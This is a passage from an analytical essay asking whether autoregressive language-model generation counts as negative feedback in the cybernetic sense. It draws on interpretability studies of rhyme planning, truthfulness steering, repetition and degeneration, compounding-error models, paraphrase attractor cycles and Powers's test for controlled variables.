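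The comparison with blood clotting fails on what makes a response a mistake. A clot in a healthy artery is a mistake because it endangers the animal, and Hill and colleagues base their analysis on goals that serve survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise ground the norms of behaviour in how a system maintains itself. By that standard a forward pass has no norms of its own, because answering "Lyon" does not impair the network's ability to run on the next prompt. The answer is a mistake only because the user wanted the capital or because training penalised such answers.

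## Finding a goal and an error signal in autoregressive sampling

Sampling feeds the network's outputs back to it as inputs, which a single forward pass does not do. This is feedback in the loose engineering sense that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow mention and then set aside. Their strict sense also requires a reference, r, and an error signal, such as the difference r − y that steers the autopilot. In sampling, y is the text written so far. It is less obvious what r is and whether anything computes the difference.

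Many feedback loops have no reference, or goal, to compare their output with. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, the output returns as input and the system howls, but it has no target sound level. Park and colleagues likewise consider two systems that influence each other merely coupled unless one is a controller, which keeps an objective and acts to regulate what it senses.

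### The prompt as a reference

The prompt is the simplest candidate for the goal. It exists before the reply begins and stays in the prefix throughout, so every pass can draw on it through attention. In the example of three numbers that must add up to 10, each pass has both the target and the sum so far in its prefix, so the prompt can serve the same function as a thermostat's setting.

A prompt is less dependable than a dial, however. "Write something nice for my aunt" doesn't describe a final condition that a judge could specify in advance. A prompt's influence can also fade over a long task, as intermediate results and error messages fill the context and the model's output comes to fit the recent text more than the original task. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem goal drift, and its remedies include inserting the task description again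 at intervals. The prompt's wording doesn't change, so an observer who reads only the prompt may credit the system with a reference that no longer affects it.

### A plan held in the activations

Prompts also leave some choices open. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second could end in "rabbit" or "habit". A model might choose one only when it reaches the end of the line, or its activations might represent a particular word from the start.

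Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a word in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. To trace what led to an output, they trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It has 30 million units called *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to wait until the last word to find one that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

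They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the line tended to end in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green", taken from another poem, the line could end in "green" even though "green" does not rhyme. The same intervention at any other token had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", which begins the comparison, and without them the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

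In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". However, features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

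The experiments identify something present that can serve as the goal, which Scheffler's missing-goal problem seemed to rule out. While the model writes "His hunger was", the word "rabbit" is not in the text, but the activations contain a representation of it that directs the writing. Changing that representation changes the word the line ends with, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles.

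But a gun aimed at a new target also hits a new spot without any feedback, so the injections are good evidence of a reference but not, by themselves, of an error signal. To detect correction, an experimenter would have to leave the plan alone and disturb the line, for instance by replacing a word in the middle and seeing whether the rest still leads to "rabbit".

### How widespread such plans are

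In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish *forward planning*, in which an internal representation causes a particular later word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also shapes the preceding words so that they lead to that word. Backward planning matters more here because the reference affects the behaviour while it is under way.

The choice between "a" and "an" can reveal a goal. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Among the five Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen analysed internally, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. The evidence from rhyming couplets was weaker. Altering features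 at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they ordinarily rhymed about 60% of the time. There was no clear sign that the words in between were chosen to lead up to the new rhyme.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found more preparation. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by shifting the activations at one token near the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. Gemma2 9B had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final word and had the model complete the rest. In every model, the new final word matched the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to that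 rhyme.

The two results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could mask a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the source of the rhyme, so only the wording could produce a rhyme.

In most models, the reference may still be the prompt. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, and these worked well for the larger models in three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, hardly responded to this change, but did switch when Ma and Rui changed the activations at the rhyming word in the first line. These models seem to keep using the first line's rhyming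 word, such as "grab it", and make little use of the rhyme information at the newline.

Some models reach the same result without a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected only the last word. But the same model sometimes planned in programming tasks. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, a "1" specifies that element. Features for this "1" helped to produce a comma eight tokens before it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

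There is less evidence for longer plans. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that on tasks with several dependent steps, the activations reliably reveal the final answer only in the last one or two steps of written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that this method shows a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". But reading a word from the activations is weaker evidence than changing it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a decoder may recover a future state because the activations encode general facts about the task, or because the decoder itself has learned to reconstruct the state. The unused rhymes that Ma and Rui found at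 the newline show why this caution is needed.

### The training distribution as a reference

Another possible goal state is text that resembles the training data, since a base model learns to predict human-written text.

The best case for this comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and can reduce a mismatch by revising the prediction or by acting. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, explains the idea in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview by Daniel Filan. Someone who predicts holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking up the cup. The theory treats preferences as fixed priors, which are predictions that experience cannot revise. Evolution has fixed a prediction of normal body temperature, so a cold person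 cannot remove the mismatch by coming to expect the cold and has to act.

A language model's weights are also fixed while it writes, so a mismatch between its predictions and its text can only shrink through what it writes next. The mismatch is usually small, though, because each token is sampled from the model's own predictions. In training, the error signal depends on a text that supplies the correct next token, and no text supplies one during sampling.

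The distribution also doesn't specify a particular final condition. It includes correct proofs, botched proofs and abandoned ones. After a mistake, it covers the ways texts with such a mistake continue, including some in which the writer never notices it. Body temperature, by contrast, has a definite target of 37 degrees, and 30 degrees is a departure from it. Later training that rewards correct or highly rated answers can make the implied target much narrower. Even then, only the training's effect on the weights is present while the model writes, so an observer would have to find out by experiment which final conditions the model's text returns to.

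### Signals that vary with the distance from the goal

The surprise of the last token, meaning how improbable it was, measures departure from the model's prediction, not from a goal, so it doesn't qualify as an error signal. If the program draws a token with probability 0.02, the surprise is −log₂(0.02), or about 5.6 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for a token with probability 0.98. A later pass may be able to estimate this from the prefix, but high surprise doesn't establish that the token was a mistake, since an ingenious step in a proof can be both surprising and right.

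Line breaks are a better candidate. Some texts limit the width of each line, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in such texts. The network keeps a running count of the characters in the line. Several attention heads compare this count with the line width, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

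Suppose the line width is 40 characters and the current line already has 35. The next word, "aluminium", needs 10 with its space, so the model should start a new line. If an experimenter replaces an earlier word on the line with one that is 6 characters shorter, 11 characters remain and "aluminium" fits. The width is r, the count is y, and the heads estimate r − y. Interventions confirmed parts of the mechanism, so the estimate affects the output and is not just readable. The count covers the text in the prefix whoever wrote it, so in sampling it would include the model's own words. So for the limited goal of keeping lines within a width, an ordinary sampler appears to have both a reference and an error signal.

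Rhyming may involve something similar. Hanna and Ameisen found features in the larger Qwen-3 models that become active near the end of the second line, direct attention back to the end of the first line, and bring its rhyme forward. The reference's effect therefore depends on how far the text has got. But that is a signal about position, which would not by itself show that the line was heading for the wrong word.

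Other signals can be read from a model's activations, but their function is less clear. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides written reasoning into ten equal parts and shows that a simple classifier can often estimate from the activations which part the model has reached, though less well in long reasoning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that activations also predict how likely a model is to behave in a certain way later, and that the features that predict behaviour differ from those that register behaviour that has already occurred. Such a forecast could support the predictive kind of feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues ascribed to the cat, if the model compared it with a goal. However accurate they are, neither kind of prediction shows that the model uses the information to correct its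 course.

### A sampler with an explicit comparator

Researchers can add the missing comparison themselves. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, did so to make the model LLaMA2-7B-Chat answer more truthfully. From labelled questions and answers they trained small classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, and kept the 24 that best distinguished true answers from false ones. After each token, the program averages the classifiers' results into a deviation p between 0 and 1. As long as p stays below a threshold β, sampling continues as usual. If p exceeds β, the program deletes the last 10 tokens and writes them again while pushing the activations towards truthfulness with strength

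r = α·p

Here r is the strength of the push, not the reference, and α sets its scale. With β = 0.45 and α = 60, a deviation of 0.3 produces no push, 0.5 a push of 30, and 0.8 a push of 48.

Every part of a control loop is easy to identify. The goal state is a deviation below β, the error signal is p, and the correction grows with p while the reply is in progress. An ordinary sampler may contain equivalent parts, but a judge has to search the network for them.

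The researchers tested several versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.50 |
| Same push at every token | 76.11 |
| Push after a deviation, without deleting anything | 62.11 |
| Deletion and a push proportional to the deviation | 80.56 |
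| Deletion and a push of constant strength | 82.08 |

Without deletion, the correction left the model worse off than no steering. An ordinary sampler faces the same restriction, because it can add words after a false statement but cannot delete the statement. In the last two rows, a constant push did slightly better than a proportional one on these open questions. A heater that is either on or off can similarly regulate a room's temperature. The proportional push did better on the multiple-choice questions.

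The comparator relies on the classifiers' ratings of truthfulness, so if they rate a false answer as truthful, the loop does not correct it. With the loop, truthful answers rose from about 67% to 94%, while informative ones fell from nearly 100% to 86%. The finding of feedback applies to the whole system, including the classifiers and the program that deletes tokens. It does not show that the language model had feedback before they were added.

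### Goals in the text and goals in the world

Some goals are conditions of the text itself, such as a rhyme, a line of the right width, a sum of 10 or a finished proof. For these goals, the text is the present state, so each pass has access to it. Whether a proof's steps follow depends on the steps and the rules of logic, so the model needs no new facts about the outside world while writing it, though it may still misjudge whether the steps follow.

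Other goals are conditions of the world, such as a room at 20 degrees or a user who can now fix a bicycle. Suppose someone asks a model to explain how to warm a room. The reply can describe the room getting warmer, but the temperature has no path into the prefix. Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the weights determine the whole reply. If W is the state of the world while the model writes, then

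I(reply; W | prompt, weights) = 0

which means that anyone who knows the prompt and the weights learns nothing more about W from the reply. Random sampling does not help, because the random draws have nothing to do with the room either.

The writing can still help. The prompt "What is 37 × 48?" already determines the answer, but a single forward pass may not compute it. A model can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, subtract 74 and reach 1,776. The extra tokens add no outside information, but they let the model work out more of what the prompt implies.

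Filan raises an objection to active inference that also applies here. If all that matters is fulfilling a prediction that one's visual field contains a cup, looking at a picture of a cup should do as well as picking one up. A model can likewise write "the room is now at 20 degrees" or "this completes the proof". Either sentence may be what a successful text would contain, but writing it doesn't warm the room or fix any gap in the proof. A judge must therefore specify whether the goal is the condition itself or a text that reports it.

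The loop can still correct disturbances that leave a trace in the text.

| Disturbance during a reply | Trace in the text | Can later tokens correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw selects an unlikely word | The word itself | Yes |
| One pass makes an arithmetic mistake | A wrong number | Yes, if a later pass recalculates it |
| The weights contain an outdated fact | None that marks it as outdated | Usually not, because later passes use the same weights |
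| The room cools down | None | No |

Sampling noise is the simplest case. If the program draws "Lyon" where the network strongly favoured "Paris", the next pass can respond to the wrong word. Greedy decoding removes this noise and leaves only the model's own mistakes. How often models recover from either is an empirical question. Similarly, a ship's navigator who works below deck from planned speeds and headings can find an arithmetic mistake by rechecking the figures, but can't detect a current carrying the ship sideways.

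### Whether agency needs a loop through the world

Kulveit argues that this limitation separates language models from living agents. When a person moves a hand, what they see changes at once. A model's replies also affect the world, since people post them online or act on them, but the effects do not return quickly to the model. Park and colleagues similarly want models of the brain to produce behaviour in a closed loop with a body and an environment. They contrast such models with transformers that control robots, because these transformers reproduce sequences of behaviour without the causal structure of such a system.

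One difficulty is that Kulveit is mainly concerned with a loop from acting to *learning*. A reply might affect a new model's weights months later, when that model trains on text that includes it. The 1943 criterion doesn't require learning, so a thermostat meets it by correcting the temperature, even if it never gets better at doing so.

If the object being judged is the network, sampling also gives the network a loop through its surroundings, much as a sheet of paper does for someone doing long division. Few people would say that the person has no goal just because the calculation affects only the paper.

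A defender of the closed-loop view can reply that the text stays as the program left it, whereas rooms cool and targets turn. A controller of text does therefore have less to cope with, which is a reason to expect less of a system that has only ever controlled its own text. But this doesn't show that correction within the text isn't negative feedback. For goals in the world, however, the closed-loop view is right about ordinary sampling, because a system cannot correct a deviation it gets no information about.

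Tools can supply the missing path without any change to the network. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, a model that acts through tools, by the rule

c(t+1) = f( c(t), a(t), o(t) )

where c is the context, a the action and o the result that comes back, such as a search result or a compiler's error message. The earlier formula for plain sampling has no term like o. An agent that controls a heater and can read a thermometer could meet every condition on the strict checklist for a room at 20 degrees. But it might also fail through what Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness, in which a model repeats its previous plan without taking the result into account. If a compiler reports a missing bracket and the model submits the same program again, the loop through the world is complete and the error has still changed nothing.

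## Loops that amplify errors or settle without correcting them

A feedback loop amplifies an error when the returned output makes the same error more likely next time, which can do more damage than leaving the error in place. The best-documented case in language models is repetition.

### Repetition as positive feedback

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue 5,000 openings from web pages. Under greedy decoding, about 74% of the continuations got stuck in repetition, compared with 0.28% of the human-written texts. The researchers also found that a phrase's probability rose each time they repeated it in the prefix, which they called a positive feedback loop. This happened with nearly every phrase they tried, including phrases of randomly chosen words.

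Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model gives each of its tokens. For example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" can be compared with its probability after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The probabilities rose with almost every further copy until they reached a ceiling.

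Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses whole sentences, that it has a 0.2 chance of repeating the previous one, and that each repetition doubles the odds of another. The chance then rises to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89. Once it passes 0.5, greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because no other sentence can be more probable. If the chance levels off at 0.95, random sampling does eventually leave the loop, after an average of 20 rounds at that level.

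Later work found the same effect in larger models and in speech. Xu and colleagues saw only weak reinforcement for sentences of random tokens, but *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that in larger models the probability of even these sentences comes close to one. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it. This is the token-replacement experiment described earlier, and it shows that a return path exists and that the feedback is positive.

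The sign of the feedback depends on the goal, however. If a user wants the same line written a hundred times, a rising probability of repetition brings the text closer to that goal. Xu and colleagues note that ordinary documents also need to repeat some words, such as the names of people and cities.

Training can change the feedback from positive to negative without changing how output returns to the input. Xu and colleagues trained their model on sentences repeated many times, with the goal of giving each token λ times the probability it had in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The program still appends every token to the prefix, but a repetition now makes the next one less likely.

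### Training on correct prefixes

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text it didn't write, so the prefix stays correct even after the model makes a mistake. During sampling, a wrong token stays in the prefix, and the model has to continue from a kind of text it may rarely have seen in training. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces its formal treatment to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues.

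Holtzman and colleagues saw a version of this error amplification when they sampled every token at temperature 1. This almost eliminated repetition, but the texts became incoherent. They measured this by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. The sampled texts had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human continuations. The researchers' explanation is that a few unlikely tokens create a context from which the model has difficulty returning to ordinary text.

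Errors in a text may also lead a model to produce more, because they make further errors more likely in the text it is predicting. A text that already contains three wrong sums probably has a careless author, so a fourth wrong sum is a reasonable prediction. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) raises this possibility for long multiplications. Models often got the last digit wrong after writing the other digits themselves, but did better when the experimenters supplied those digits correctly. Other research had found that a model's internal states can indicate whether the text so far is wrong. If the network uses that information to continue making errors, its error signal increases the error, like the ship whose rudder turns it further off course.

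*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the tendency of past errors to produce new ones "self-conditioning". It describes this as a negative feedback loop, meaning a harmful one, but in cybernetic terms the feedback is positive. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns from the context helped considerably, because it left fewer of the model's own mistakes there. That remedy works only for tasks that don't depend on the deleted turns. It also weakens the feedback by returning less of the model's past output as input, without correcting any errors.

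### The compounding-error argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, turned this worry into a general argument against autoregressive models. Suppose that each token has a chance ε of taking the text off track, independently of the others, and that the text can never get back. The chance that it is still on track after n tokens is then

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.007 after 500. However small ε is, a long enough text will almost certainly fail.

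*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects to treating all tokens alike, since some depend on distant parts of the text and others hardly at all. If only 10 of the 500 tokens can introduce a serious error, and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of success is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A model can therefore write long correct texts just by rarely making serious mistakes, so such texts don't by themselves show that the model corrects its errors.

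The assumption that nothing recovers matters more for the question of feedback. Let c be the chance, at each token, that a text which has gone off track gets back on. If s(t) is the chance of being on track after t tokens, then

s(t+1) = (1 − ε)·s(t) + c·(1 − s(t))

The first term covers texts that stay on track, and the second those that return to it. s settles at c / (c + ε), and its distance from that value is multiplied by 1 − ε − c with each token. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the share settles at 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91.

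| Recovery chance c | On track after 10 tokens | After 100 | After 500 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The four rows hardly differ after 10 tokens. After 500, the results depend almost entirely on c, so the argument depends on whether and how often correction occurs. We cannot determine that from the formula, because c is one of its inputs.

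A recovery term does not help when every token has to be right, as in a password. The chance of writing 100 tokens without an error is still 0.37 when c is 0.1. Recovery can help in a proof, where the next sentence can withdraw a false step.

Papers from 2026 still assume that a model cannot recover from an early error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that a model cannot roll back such an error. The wrong token does stay in the text, but later tokens can correct it. For example, a model asked for three numbers that sum to 10 can write "2, 3, 6, no, 5". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures success by the distance between the output and a reference text of the same length, and assumes that extending both texts never brings them closer together. Writing "no, 5" therefore cannot reduce this distance, even though it fully corrects the error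 if the goal is a correct final set of numbers.

### Recovery by luck

*Faith and Fate* (2023) derived the same ceiling, c / (c + ε), for success at tasks that apply one operation repeatedly, but it expected success to fall almost to zero because it assumed that c is far smaller than ε. In that paper, c is the chance that a step starting from a wrong intermediate result reaches the right one by accident, which is rare in calculations with large numbers. If c is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, the long-run share is about 1%.

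That value is reasonable for a process that never checks for errors. A model that recalculated a doubtful step could have a much higher c, so the assumption already excludes the behaviour in dispute.

A high c doesn't prove that a model is checking its work either. *Faith and Fate* also compared models' written working with the correct steps for multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit one. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% followed working with at least one error. The paper suggests that the models had memorised many products, so the right answer appeared whatever the working contained. These cases would count as recoveries if we looked only at whether the text became correct again. But negative feedback requires the answer to depend on the error, and an answer that is the same after correct and incorrect working does not.

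### Restarting and failing again

Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, often do react to their mistakes, but they can also get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had been trained to imitate, looped in 4%. The smaller model's rate rose from 13% on the easiest problems to 51% on the hardest.

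One of its problems asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. The model correctly split this into divisibility by 2 and by 11, made a mistake with the 11, and eventually reached a contradiction. It started the analysis again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction, several times over. The contradiction works as an error signal, since it changes what the model does next. Yet the new attempt is no closer to the answer than the old one, so the reduction that negative feedback requires is missing. (Agents that resubmit a failed tool call have a similar problem.)

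Self-reinforcement explains only part of this repetition. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to search for a goal in a branching graph, returning to the start after each dead end. At successive visits to the same junction, the model's most probable branch was the same 80% of the time, and its second most probable branch was the same 60% of the time. The record of earlier choices in the text could explain the first figure but not the second, because greedy decoding never chooses the second most probable branch. Some of the repetition therefore comes from a bias in the learned probabilities, which produces the same mistake whenever a similar decision comes up.

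The return path then makes the loop harder to leave. In another version of the task, one training example in a thousand was a walk that went back and forth for ever. These examples made almost no difference at first, but once the model had gone back and forth a few times, the probability of another round rose towards 1.

A higher temperature gets most models out of such loops, but the random draws don't depend on whether the text is on track, so any correction happens by chance. In one version of the graph task, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly.

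### A model fed its own expected next token

Repetition grows until it reaches a ceiling, and the text then settles into a cycle. To study settling mathematically, Jones replaced the chosen token with something continuous. The network reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x and computes logits z(x) for the next token. The program then averages the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and puts the average in the place of x:

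F(x) = Eᵀ·softmax(z(x)/T)

E is the table of token vectors, or embeddings, and T is the temperature. If "it" has a probability of 0.6 and "there" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "it" plus 0.4 times the vector for "there". Nothing is drawn at random and the input never gets longer, so every later input depends only on x.

Whether the loop settles depends on what happens to a small difference between two inputs. One step multiplies it by the derivative of F, which Jones splits into three factors:

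DF = (1/T)·Σ·J

J measures how strongly the network's final hidden vector responds to a change in its input. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities, so it is large when very different tokens compete and close to zero when one token dominates. (In models that use separate vectors for input and output, a cross-covariance between the two takes its place.)

For example, suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and the second has probability p. Then Σ is p(1 − p). With J = 6 and T = 1, a small difference grows by a factor of 1.5 when p is 0.5 and shrinks to about 6% of its size when p is 0.99.

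Temperature affects two of the factors. At a very high temperature, 1/T is tiny, every difference shrinks, and the loop settles on the same point wherever it starts. At a very low temperature, the leading token takes nearly all the probability, and Σ shrinks faster than 1/T grows unless two tokens are almost tied. The loop then approaches greedy decoding with a memory of one token, which must eventually repeat. Between these extremes, small differences can keep growing. Jones classes the loop as chaotic if they grow on average and it never settles into a cycle. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interrupted by stretches of periodic text.

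Steering means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Jones built a steering vector from the difference between the activations for philosophical sentences, such as a question about consciousness, and those for neutral ones. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the vector produced chaos mainly by changing which tokens competed. Random vectors of the same length made slightly more of the tested settings chaotic, so the philosophical content was not essential. The loop moved between repetition and chaos in all three model families, at sizes up to 72 billion parameters.

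The cycles are visible in the text. At one setting, the small model writes either "is it is it" without end or "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph, depending only on where the loop starts. For a nearby setting, Jones proved by computer that a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle both exist and that each attracts nearby states. Text can also repeat when the loop has not settled into a cycle. In one run, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token sequence for 2,000 steps while their probabilities varied chaotically.

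Jones warns that ordinary sampling with a growing context is a different system. It feeds back one whole token instead of an average, and it never returns to exactly the same state because the prefix keeps getting longer. On 4,000 multiplications, sampled answers were correct 7.1 percentage points less often for prompts that made the continuous loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty. The study therefore shows what feedback through a trained network can do, but not how often this happens in ordinary generation.

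### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found settling in text that ordinary models had written. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round started from the latest version alone:

T(n+1) = P(T(n))

The versions alternated between two groups, although a sentence can be phrased in so many ways that they might have drifted further apart. One sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate called it a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

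To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. English sentences scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.60 with Llama-3-70B. Polishing a text or translating it back and forth produced similar cycles. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to such tasks being reversible, so the previous version is always a good answer to the current one.

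They then tried to break the cycle.

| Change to the procedure | Similarity without it | Similarity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms (5% of the text each round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words at random (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swap words around (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Ask for more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |

By comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase had a similarity of only about 0.32. The cycle also persisted under random switching between prompts and between four models. Higher temperatures made the versions less alike, but the alternation continued until the output turned into nonsense. Part of the stability may come from keeping the most probable of ten candidates in each round, since choosing a less probable one weakened the cycle.

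### What a stable cycle lacks

These cycles withstand interference, which makes it tempting to call them goals. The mathematics adds to the temptation. If F is a loop in one dimension that settles at a point x*, a small deviation e from that point obeys

e(t+1) ≈ F′(x*)·e(t)

When F′(x*) is 0.5, the deviation halves at every step, as the ship's did with a gain of 0.5. Any attracting point has such a factor between −1 and 1, so we cannot tell from shrinking deviations alone whether a system is correcting its course or only coming to rest. The ball in the bowl illustrates the same objection. Jones describes a loop that is very similar to the ball. In this loop, the transformer is removed and the averaged vector passes straight to an output that uses the same embeddings. A quantity that behaves like energy then falls at every step until the loop stops moving.

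Opening a window to see whether a thermostat restores the room's temperature does not distinguish the cases either, because editing 5% of a paraphrase and seeing the old wording return is the same kind of observation.

A better experiment changes only the reference. An observer who knows a thermostat's new setting can predict the temperature at which the room will settle. Steering and sampling temperature also change where a language-model loop settles, but they are poor candidates for a reference. A vector built from philosophical sentences does not specify "is it is it" as the state to reach, and at the same setting a different starting point leads to a different text. Control engineers normally supply the reference from outside the system. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes external controllers that monitor a model's outputs and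 return corrective signals, which gives the combined system a target that somebody can state in advance.

In the paraphrasing experiment, the prompt is the obvious candidate for what sets the goal, but its instruction to vary the grammar and syntax conflicts with the cycle. If variety is the goal state, the loop settled in an error. The instruction lowered the similarity from 0.80 to 0.67 but did not eliminate the alternation.

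Each round gave the model only the latest version, so the loop contained no signal that the model was about to reproduce the version before it. When Wang and colleagues also included that earlier version and asked for something different from both, the model stopped alternating between two forms and began to rotate among three.

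## Testing whether generation corrects its deviations

Even a paraphrasing cycle tends to return to its old wording after a disturbance, so a return to an earlier state is weak evidence of correction. An observer also needs to know what the goal is, what the disturbance would have done if nothing had opposed it, and whether the response depended on the error. The American engineer William T. Powers developed a procedure of this kind for studying people and animals, and experimenters can adapt it to text.

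### Powers's test for a controlled variable

Suppose Mr Smith is walking down the street. He is moving his legs and wearing out his shoes, and he may also be calming down after an argument or going to buy a newspaper. We can't tell which of these effects he intends just by watching him. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* applies Powers's test, which relies on people resisting disturbances to whatever they are controlling and letting other disturbances pass. If he is out for exercise, he should turn down a lift. If he wants a newspaper, he should change direction when he hears that the corner shop has run out but a vending machine the other way has not.

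The test has four steps:

1. Name the goal, as a particular variable and the state it should be in.
2. Disturb the variable.
3. Predict what would happen if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare the prediction with what does happen.

If the variable ends up nearer to the goal than predicted, something opposed the disturbance. If it ends up further away than predicted, something added to the disturbance.

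Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, ran the test on people at a computer screen. Four short bars drifted up and down, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject chose one bar and held it steady. Powers calculated how much each bar would have moved if the handle and the disturbance had been unrelated. If each alone would give a bar a variance of 9, unrelated movements would give 18, and a variance of 0.5 would mean that the handle was cancelling the disturbance. In the experiment, the chosen bar moved far less than predicted, while over ten-minute runs the other three moved about as much as predicted.

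The same comparison gives the sign of the feedback. Let U be the change in the action for each unit of deviation, V the change in the deviation for each unit of action, and d the effect that a steady disturbance would have by itself. Once things settle, the deviation e satisfies e = UV·e + d, so

e = d / (1 − UV)

Engineers call the product UV the loop gain.

| Loop gain UV | Share of the disturbance that remains | Feedback |
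|---|---|---|
| −30 | 3% | Strongly negative |
| −1 | 50% | Weakly negative |
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 0.5 | 200% | Positive |

At a loop gain of 1 or more, the deviation never settles and the formula no longer applies. Powers estimated that practised subjects reached a loop gain of −30 or stronger.

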